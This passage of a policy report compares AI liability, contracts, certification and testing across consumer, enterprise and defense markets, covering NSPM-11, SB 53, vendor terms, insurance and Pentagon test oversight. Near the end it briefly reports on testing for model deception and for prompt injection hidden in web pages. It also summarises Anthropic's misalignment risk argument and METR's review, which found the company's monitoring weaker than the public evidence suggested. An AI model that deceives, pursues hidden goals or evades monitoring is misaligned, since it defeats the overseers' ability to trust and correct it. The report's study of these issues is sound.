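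The graded requirements of Europe's AI Act also do not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The Act still covers the civilian uses of a product sold to both a ministry of defense and a bank.

The American military has its own graded rules, which bind the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and, for many of them, review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a language model that recommends targets to an officer would normally fall outside the definition. *Defining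 Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for widening the definition to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published one by the deadline or since. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved separate rules, but the committee's vote did not make them law.

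### What NSPM-11 wants tested

NSPM-11 contains the most direct statement of what the American government wants from military AI. Its assurance section requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also carry out "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability.

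Most of that list falls in the grid's rows for data security, availability and reliability, and human control. User welfare is missing. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance in a separate section, which makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the ban but doesn't require tests of whether the tools resist such use. It mentions minimising harm to civilians as a benefit of AI but doesn't require agencies to test for it. Its definition of incident response covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, so a system that worked as intended and killed bystanders would not trigger it. This is close to what the buyer-power explanation predicts, although the claims that matter to the buyer can also protect outsiders, since a reliable targeting tool should hit fewer wrong buildings.

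Opinions differ on how much the memorandum changed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC objects that the new memorandum replaced a Biden-era one with a detailed framework that prohibited some uses, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing their risks. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change. He points out that both memoranda rest on human responsibility within the chain of command, but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry that out.

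EPIC's point matters more to whether duties follow risk, because the old framework graded uses by their danger and NSPM-11 does not. The memorandum orders a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, which could bring the grading back. That policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", and those rules require extra testing for high-impact uses.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), stresses a different change. The Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas NSPM-11, he writes, "brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract". So suppliers will learn their duties from their contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the same in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline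 Procurement* (2026), and advises AI providers to watch for the documents that the memorandum ordered.

The most important of these documents would set out standardised methods for testing and evaluating national security AI. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them. No public version seems to have appeared, so outsiders can't yet read how the military must test its AI. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because they only had to submit the methods for White House review, and the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate". Guidance that the NSA (2026) and other agencies released in October covers preparing for AI incidents, not testing methods.

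The memorandum also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a supplier, soldier or civilian can't use it to force an agency to run tests it has skipped.

### Rules that apply to the model itself

Some newer rules apply to the most capable models, whoever buys them. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or require an outside audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is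 about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Separate suicides that a chatbot contributed to over several years would not qualify, however many people died. The definition also expressly excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so the law omits what may be the most dangerous use of AI in the defense market, though it seems to cover every market.

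New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the California model and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The White House wants fewer such state laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* mentions a December 2025 order on federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the California and New York acts stand unless Congress or a court intervenes.

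The EU has stronger means of enforcement. The AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and a voluntary code of practice offers them a way to comply. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to test for dangers such as help with weapons and loss of human control, and normally to involve independent outside evaluators. The duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some of this testing may also benefit military customers, but the Act's military exclusion covers any version altered exclusively for them.

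The US federal government has relied on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 mainly concerns the use of AI for cyberattacks. It gave three agencies, including the NSA, 60 days to develop classified benchmarks and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary. The order also sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine such a model before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days before a developer gave the model to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

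The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* notes that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing or approval. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part.

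The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI) followed on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies accepted voluntary standards that include independent audits and protection against unintended access to their systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives "police yourselves" as the last of three instructions that sum up the terms.

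The Accord now has deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. These auditors could provide the outside check that SB 53 lacks. But an auditor that a company selects and pays may not meet Brundage and colleagues' proposed test of independence, and the Accord sets no fines. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, which would give the commitments some legal force.

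### Whether duties rise with risk

The table orders four tasks by the worst harm a single failure could plausibly cause, and lists what American law requires of the model's supplier and of others.

| Task | Worst plausible harm | Duties and liability of the supplier | Duties of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a travel form | A leaked itinerary | Mostly contract terms | The employer or agency protects its own data |
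| Screening a loan applicant | A family wrongly refused a home loan | Mostly contract terms | The lender validates the model and explains refusals |
| Talking for months with a distressed teenager | A death | Product liability, companion-chatbot laws and FTC action | Few |
| Recommending a target for a strike | Many deaths | Contract terms, with limited exposure to lawsuits | The Pentagon tests the system, and commanders answer for its use |

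The supplier has more legal duties when a teenager uses the chatbot than when the task is filling in a travel form, but its duties fall again for the most dangerous task. Ranking the tasks by total harm across all users might move loan screening above the chatbot, because a biased model can affect thousands of applicants. Even then, duties wouldn't rise consistently with harm, because suppliers also have few legal duties over lending.

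For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires a lot of testing and assigns it to the government, which knows the mission best. This is consistent with the risk explanation. That explanation works less well for a general-purpose model that advises a human, because the strictest reviews don't apply and the required test methods aren't public. The government also can't easily repeat the tests that a developer runs during training.

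None of these texts shows whether anyone complies. A framework published under SB 53 isn't evidence that the developer follows it, and a bank's duty to validate a model doesn't ensure that the validation is any good. Military practice has had at least one outside check, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said that no requirements for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Nine had at least begun to establish oversight bodies. Ten projects can't represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and GAO surveyed them in mid-2025, before NSPM-11 existed.

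The rules had also changed by the time GAO reported. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy described responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. An official could meet that standard by removing a supplier's restriction, without running any tests. By February, the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions, and officials told GAO that it was unlikely to hire more people during a restructuring.

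## Consumer terms, enterprise contracts and insurance

American courts mostly leave a business's financial losses to contract, so a supplier's terms largely determine how much the supplier will pay for a wrong answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish separate terms for consumers and businesses. Businesses get much better terms on copyright and data, but hardly any more protection against wrong answers.

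### The published terms

The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) with three business agreements: the May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google Cloud's general terms (2025). *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows the same cap on damages in a version of the OpenAI agreement still live in October 2026.

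| Term | Public (OpenAI, Anthropic) | OpenAI business | Anthropic business | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | Service matches its documentation; no promise of accuracy | None on quality or accuracy | None on quality beyond specific promises |
| Cap on damages | $100 or recent fees, whichever is greater (12 months' for OpenAI, six for Anthropic) | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees; $5,000 for free services |
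| Indemnity from supplier | None | Intellectual property claims, uncapped | Intellectual property claims, uncapped | Intellectual property claims, uncapped |
| Uptime | No promise | No figure in the main agreement | No promise | Separate service-level agreements |
| Notice of a data breach | Left to the law | Left to a data processing addendum | Left to a data processing addendum | Left to a data processing addendum |
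| Training on customer data | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the customer agrees | No | Only uses that the addendum allows |
| Audit | None | Copy of a security audit, once a year | Left to the addendum | Left to the addendum |
| Notice of changes to the service | OpenAI gives notice before ending a service; Anthropic may change or end one without notice | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | No set period | 12 months before ending a service or breaking an interface, with exceptions |

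Google's consumer terms also exclude indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas. In a summary of Google's generative AI terms, ConductAtlas notes that Google employees may review conversations with the Gemini chatbot to improve the AI.

The audit that OpenAI shares with businesses covers its security policies and controls. It is evidence for the data security claim, but not for accuracy or resistance to misuse. Customers can't freely test for misuse themselves, because OpenAI forbids businesses and consumers to bypass its safety measures, and red-teaming often involves trying to bypass them. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbors to protect people who do such research in good faith.

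None of the three business agreements clearly requires the supplier to warn a customer when it replaces a model with a version that uses the same interface but answers differently. A bank might spend months validating a model and not be told that it has changed. OpenAI must give notice only if there is a material loss of functionality, and a higher error rate on loan documents might not count.

Smaller AI suppliers often offer less. A March 2025 benchmark by TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and Stanford's CodeX center found that 33% of AI vendors indemnified customers against intellectual property claims and 17% of contracts promised that the product would match its documentation. It also found that 88% of vendors capped their own liability and 92% claimed broad rights to use customer data. TermScout appears to have drawn on contracts in its own database rather than a random sample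 of the market, so the exact percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole market. They would also exclude concessions that large customers negotiated privately.

### Which losses move to the supplier

Businesses have shifted copyright risk more successfully than any other. If a third party sues a company for publishing text or code that OpenAI's model generated, OpenAI will pay the resulting damages and legal costs without a cap. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend this protection to customers of its API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but the clause doesn't mention ChatGPT Business, the plan aimed at smaller firms. Google limits its indemnity for output to listed services that the customer pays for, according to wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

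Under one exception to OpenAI's indemnity, a customer loses coverage if it disabled or ignored OpenAI's relevant filtering or safety features. This gives companies a financial reason, which consumers lack, to leave those features on, but it doesn't require OpenAI to show anyone that the features work.

Businesses can shift only part of their data losses to the AI provider. If OpenAI breaks its security commitments, the customer can claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, which the agreement normally excludes. But OpenAI's liability is still capped at 12 months' fees unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Anthropic excludes lost data and lost profits even then. A company that pays little for a model but gives it valuable files therefore carries most of the risk itself.

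The customer is responsible for wrong or harmful output. OpenAI makes businesses solely responsible for evaluating accuracy, and Anthropic requires them to warn their own users to check factual claims. OpenAI's service terms also make the user responsible for supervising agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, and for what those agents do, however little the user knows about how they fail. Google Cloud's October 2026 revision extended its usage restrictions, including the ban on high-risk activities, to AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

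Some disclaimers can also affect how a product is regulated. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, but its service terms exclude diagnosing or treating illness as an intended use. This exclusion may help limit damages and keep the product outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices.

### What a larger buyer can negotiate

The published terms are only a starting point for large customers. A signed order form overrides OpenAI's standard agreement where the two conflict and protects the customer from most later changes to the terms. Google's standard terms don't apply to a customer that has signed a separate offline agreement. Such contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often a bank or hospital gets a higher cap or a promise about accuracy.

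One negotiated version is public. In April 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that wrote the car safety standards of the 1960s, approved a version of the OpenAI services agreement for federal customers. It makes several changes:

- The customer no longer has to indemnify OpenAI.
- The cap on damages doesn't apply to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence, or to fraud.
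- OpenAI can't use government content to train models or for other commercial advantage unless the customer agrees.
- OpenAI must keep providing the service during a contract dispute, and it can no longer suspend an agency merely for breaking its usage policies. It can still do so in a security emergency.

The last change protects the customer's access but weakens a safeguard against misuse by that customer. Otherwise, much of the agreement is the same as the one a small business accepts online. OpenAI still disclaims accuracy, the general liability cap is 12 months' fees, and the agency gets the same annual security report. The agreement gives the federal government, one of the largest buyers, no extra testing, though the government may get some elsewhere, especially in military contracts.

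Some of these changes reflect legal constraints rather than bargaining strength. Federal agencies generally can't promise to pay unlimited future losses, and a statute already governs their contract disputes, so OpenAI had to drop some of its standard clauses to sell to them.

### A $500,000 mistake

Suppose a freight company runs a chatbot on OpenAI's API and pays OpenAI $120,000 a year. The chatbot wrongly tells an exporter that a shipment needs no licence. Customs officers hold the goods, and the exporter loses a $500,000 sale. The exporter sues the freight company and wins the full amount.

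The freight company will probably recover nothing from OpenAI. OpenAI promised that the service would match its documentation, not that its answers would be right. Even if the freight company proved that OpenAI broke that promise, an arbitrator might treat the exporter's lost sale as an indirect loss, which the agreement excludes. If the arbitrator counted it as a direct loss, the cap would limit the award to $120,000, and the freight company would bear the other $380,000.

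The exporter could try suing OpenAI instead, but it has no rights under OpenAI's contract with the freight company, and the economic loss rule would probably block a claim outside that contract. If the exporter won anyway, the freight company would have to reimburse OpenAI, because the standard agreement makes customers indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications. The cap doesn't limit that indemnity, so the freight company could owe the whole $500,000 plus OpenAI's legal fees.

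Google Cloud's terms contain a similar indemnity, with exclusions that the freight company might be able to use. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, covering claims related to the customer's data, inputs from the customer or its users, and uses that break Anthropic's rules. Lawyers could dispute whether a claim over a wrong answer to an exporter's question is "related to" that input.

If the $500,000 were instead damages for copyright infringement, OpenAI would pay all of it unless an exception applied.

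Now suppose a private individual asks ChatGPT directly whether a vintage car needs an export licence. She gets the same wrong answer and loses a $500,000 sale. OpenAI's consumer terms put the use of its output at her "sole risk". Even if she had a valid claim, the terms would cap OpenAI's liability at $240 if she paid $20 a month, or $100 if she used the free version. Under Anthropic's terms, the caps would be $120 and $100. She would normally have to pursue the claim individually in arbitration, unless she had opted out in time or went to a small claims court.

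She would have been better off getting the wrong answer from the freight company. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake, and she could make a similar claim against a business serving her. The freight company might have its own disclaimers, but at least it would be selling her a service it expected her to rely on.

Both companies' terms state that some laws restrict consumer liability caps, and ConductAtlas observes that EU consumer law may make such caps unenforceable. American courts are also less willing to enforce them for physical injury than for lost money. For harms such as suicide, a claim by a consumer's family may therefore cost a supplier far more than a claim by any business whose chatbot gave a wrong answer.

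### Insurance

Whether the freight company's insurer would pay depends on the policy, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. General liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses, so this exclusion would matter little to the freight company but much more to the maker of a companion chatbot. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that include professional liability, which could leave the freight company paying the full $500,000.

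Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for AI exclusions. They also recommend that governments buying frontier AI require its developers to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells such insurance and would benefit from this recommendation.

Insurers have two good reasons to be cautious. First, they have few past claims from which to set a price. If one customer has a 1% chance each year of a $500,000 error and another has a 4% chance, their expected annual losses are $5,000 and $20,000. An insurer that can't tell these customers apart may charge both too much or refuse both. Second, thousands of companies may depend on the same model, so one bad update could cause them all to claim at once, whereas house fires in different cities are mostly unrelated.

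Specialist insurers try to solve the pricing problem by testing AI systems. Munich Re has offered guarantees on AI performance since 2018 and examines a system before covering it. Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model's performance and covers liability if the model later falls short. The AI Underwriting Company links its cover to the AIUC-1 standard, which requires repeated technical tests. Such tests let the insurer observe how much care a customer takes, as Shavell's model requires.

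These tests mostly put pressure on the insured company. An insurer that pays the freight company's claim can usually sue only where the freight company could have sued, so it is bound by the same disclaimer and $120,000 cap. The insurer may persuade the freight company to test its chatbot better or use it for fewer tasks, but it has little influence over OpenAI unless many insurers insist on the same evidence about the underlying model.

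### Liability as a product of bargaining

The history of the copyright indemnity supports the buyer-power explanation, although no single buyer had to negotiate for it. Google announced its version in 2023 and put it in its public service terms, so customers would receive it, in Google Cloud's words, "without needing to amend their existing agreement". Anthropic announced its own in December 2023, after OpenAI had made a similar offer, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Suppliers were competing for customers whose lawyers worried about copyright. Small businesses got the indemnity too, but consumers, who had no lawyers involved, did not.

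This promise makes a supplier liable, which gives it a reason to test whether its model reproduces protected work. In this case, buyer power affects effort by creating liability. But the promise may have added little to suppliers' costs. Copyright owners were already suing AI developers over training data, so suppliers had to contest many of the same legal issues whether or not they protected their customers.

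Suppliers may also accept liability for the risks they can already control. They choose the training data and run the security systems, while the customer decides whether to let a chatbot advise exporters. It makes sense for whoever can reduce a risk at the lowest cost to bear it. If contracts do this, they partly reflect existing effort rather than cause it. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta products and states that they "have not been subjected to the same Security Measures and auditing" as its other services. The lack of liability may permit less auditing, or OpenAI may refuse liability because it hasn't finished the auditing.

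Liability is a weaker explanation for work on accuracy, because suppliers owe businesses almost nothing for wrong answers under these terms. Any large effort to make answers more reliable must have another motive. One is keeping customers like the freight company, which can take its $120,000 a year elsewhere. One account of that size wouldn't justify much testing, but the same error rate affects every customer, and businesses can measure it on their own documents before they renew. The individual with the vintage car can also cancel her $20 subscription, but she is much less likely to have measured the error rate.

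## Testing and certification: published records and surveys

AI suppliers owe customers little for wrong answers, but they still test how their models behave and publish some of the results. Most of this testing seems to happen once, on the model that all three markets share. When a model enters the enterprise or defense market, most of the publicly documented further checks concern data security.

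### What system cards cover

A system card usually covers a model regardless of who buys it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, reported tests for weapons assistance, responses to harmful requests and signs of deception. The same results applied to the Claude app and the API that businesses use. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, listed both the consumer Gemini app and Google's business cloud platform as ways to access the model.

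Sharing tests saves money, but a product can behave differently from the model inside it because each product adds its own instructions and filters. OpenAI cautions in several system cards that results may vary slightly in production for this reason. A bank that writes its own instructions and connects the model to its own files makes a much bigger change, and no system card covers the resulting system.

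Some system cards cover a particular product. In July 2025 OpenAI published one for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and acts for its user, and reported how well it resisted malicious instructions hidden in web pages. In October 2025 an addendum to the GPT-5 card compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model on conversations about mental health emergencies and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI said it would make these tests standard for future models. Businesses and armed forces would then get models that had undergone tests designed for consumers, even if they had not requested those tests.

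Government versions are much harder to assess. Claude Gov, Google's Gemini for Government and the military version of ChatGPT don't appear to have their own public cards. Anthropic's statement about Claude Gov's safety testing doesn't include the results. Secrecy also limits the evidence about the public models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has tested Claude models for nuclear risks, but Anthropic's cards give few details.

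Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further than a system card. It is 186 pages long and resembles the assurance cases that military engineers use. Its argument about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals that its developer didn't intend, rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Much of the argument concerns Anthropic's internal use of models. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm through customers' use unlikely by comparison, so this unusually detailed public assurance isn't mainly about consumer, enterprise or defense deployments.

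### What business customers have to test again

A business can't learn from a system card whether a model will read its loan documents correctly. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, argue that general benchmarks help a company choose a model but don't show that the company's product is ready. A model that ranks first at coding may still break a financial company's formatting rules.

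Many businesses use a design called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant company documents and the model writes an answer from them. The software may find the wrong document, or the model may ignore the right one. A tester who looks only at the final answer can't tell which part failed, and may miss a failure when the answer is right by luck. Badagi and colleagues therefore want companies to test the two parts separately. They also want the tests to run continuously, so that customers notice when a supplier's update changes how an application behaves.

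They work for Thoughtworks, a consultancy that stands to gain if companies take this advice. But the advice fits the standard contracts, which make customers responsible for checking accuracy. Customers may therefore do much of the assurance work in the enterprise market, but they seldom publish their results.

### What the certificates examine

Business customers commonly ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls. Every report must cover security, and it can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

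Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet the company's stated objectives, so it does not necessarily cover wrong answers. If a supplier promises nothing about the accuracy of its model's answers, the auditor has little to check.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. A certified organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility for the systems and have a process for verifying that they work. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. But the standard sets no maximum rate of wrong answers or successful attacks, so two companies whose models differ widely in these rates could both pass.

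AIUC-1, the standard tied to specialist AI insurance, assesses behaviour more directly. It requires technical tests at least every quarter and covers harmful and unreliable output as well as security. It also applies to a particular product, so a certificate can reflect the product's instructions and filters, which a model-level test misses.

Federal agencies rely on FedRAMP, a program that reviews the security of cloud services. Under its established process, an independent assessor checks a service against a list of controls, 323 for moderate-impact systems and 410 for high-impact ones. The controls cover areas such as who can log in, how the supplier encrypts data and what it does after a break-in. None requires testing whether a chatbot's answers are true. The Pentagon's Impact Levels build on these controls and add rules about where data sits, who may handle it and how separate the system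 must be from other customers' systems.

A military system also needs an authority to operate, a senior official's formal acceptance of the risk of running it in a given environment. The official can grant it despite known weaknesses if there is a plan to fix them. The official can consider how often a model invents facts, but the standard paperwork describes security controls.

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Evidence about model behaviour |
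|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Accounting firm | Controls over security and up to four other areas | Usually none |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | The organisation's process for managing AI risks | Indirect, with no required score |
| AIUC-1 | Auditor and technical testers | One product's security, safety and reliability | Substantial |
| FedRAMP | Independent security assessor | Security controls of a cloud service | Almost none |
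| Impact Levels | Pentagon security staff | Extra protection for sensitive or classified data | Almost none |
| Authority to operate | Senior government official | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable in one environment | Usually little, though the official can ask for more |

The military's purchasing rules have a similar bias. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced two invented programs, one with AI and one without, through the planning documents that the Pentagon requires for software. The rules gave clear directions on cybersecurity but weak or no directions on the origin of training data, when to retrain a model and what to do if its performance declined. Supplementary guides filled some of these gaps, but each program office had to find and interpret them. Because the programs were invented, the exercise can't show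 what real offices do, and a conscientious office could do far more than the rules require.

### The Pentagon's independent test office

Weapons undergo operational testing, in which military personnel use a system under realistic conditions. Chatbot testing has no close equivalent. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, approves the test plans for major programs and gives Congress its own assessment of the results.

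Those verdicts are often unfavorable. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems in the year to September 2025 and found four fully effective. It rated six of 12 able to survive attack and three of 13 suitable. Suitability covers reliability, safety and training. The samples are small, but over the previous nine years only 53% of the systems it judged were effective and 48% suitable. The office also grades the tests, and found 16 of 26 adequate. Developers usually publish a system card after deciding to release the model, so system cards seldom include a finding that a model is unfit for its purpose.

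In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, although staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The list of programs under oversight shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later.

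Not all the posts had been filled. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* puts the number of civilian staff before the cut at 106. On that count, programs per civilian employee rose from about 2.5 to 3.8, even though the list of programs was shorter. Some staff told GAO that they had taken on programs in fields they didn't know, and an interrupted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

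Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. GAO didn't identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. It was concerned that this had become more likely, particularly for programs on a fast-track purchasing route. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programs, and its staff feared that the armed services might choose that route to avoid tests. GAO raised with Congress whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programs.

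Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year. He has also defended faster purchasing in general, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This position is coherent if more people die because weapons arrive late than because they are flawed. It also means that a very powerful buyer can choose less assurance, even for equipment its own personnel depend on.

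The test office does not appear to test general-purpose chatbots. Its list of 30 September 2025 includes none, although it does include clerical tools such as payroll systems and the Pentagon's office software. A listed command system might contain a language model, and the list predates the launch of GenAI.mil in December 2025. GenAI.mil could qualify under the criterion of high congressional or departmental interest, but there is no public sign that the office has taken it on. The reorganisation also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies. The 2025 contracts with frontier developers don't make clear what testing took place, because the government redacted much of what it released.

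The office's published record has also become harder to find. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has reposted the reports. The Pentagon called this a security measure, even though the law requires an unclassified annual report and the files were still on its website in mid-August. Two Democratic members of Congress demanded an explanation from Hegseth in a letter, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

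### Whose idea of acceptable risk?

Testing can't establish that a system is safe enough until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI developers have taken over this decision and set weaker standards than defense engineers use. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry.

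Khlaaf and West start from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both. In their view, the companies justify this by invoking an arms race with China and speculative existential dangers, and use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in ways that have lost their engineering meaning. If the military adopts the companies' methods, it could approve systems that its established standards would reject.

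MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, puts an accident in its most severe category if it could kill one person. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A software error that could kill ten people would therefore fall in the military standard's most severe category but far below OpenAI's threshold.

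The best reply is that the two documents serve different purposes. OpenAI's framework determines when a general-purpose model needs special safeguards, and it doesn't imply that ten deaths are acceptable. Whoever builds the model into a military system must still assess that system. The military method also requires an estimate of how likely each accident is, and nobody has a reliable estimate for a general-purpose model.

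This reply is convincing only if somebody carries out the second assessment. There is no public evidence of one for military chatbots, and GAO found gaps in the requirements for some of the Pentagon AI projects it surveyed. Khlaaf and West's claim that the companies' thresholds are weaker is therefore unfair as a reading of what the thresholds are for, but it is much stronger as a warning about what happens when a buyer treats them as sufficient.

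The two sides also disagree about comparing AI with people. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. If analysts and a model each misidentify 20 of 1,000 buildings, the analysts' mistakes might be scattered, while the model's might all be clinics with an unusual roof. The model's pattern could be far more dangerous despite the equal error rate. A commander choosing between the analysts and the model still needs some comparison, so it is sensible to compare the kinds of error as well as the rate.

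### Outside reviews of a developer's claims

Brundage and colleagues proposed graded audits in January 2026 partly because developers control so much of the existing outside review. At their level 2, auditors would see more private information and examine the whole company. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. Audit findings would lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer held, which might happen within weeks of a model update.

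METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to this with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of models automating AI research. The review found that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. The outside review therefore improved the argument, though this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone ran new tests.

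In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. That reason will stop applying as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

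Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but removed nothing. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

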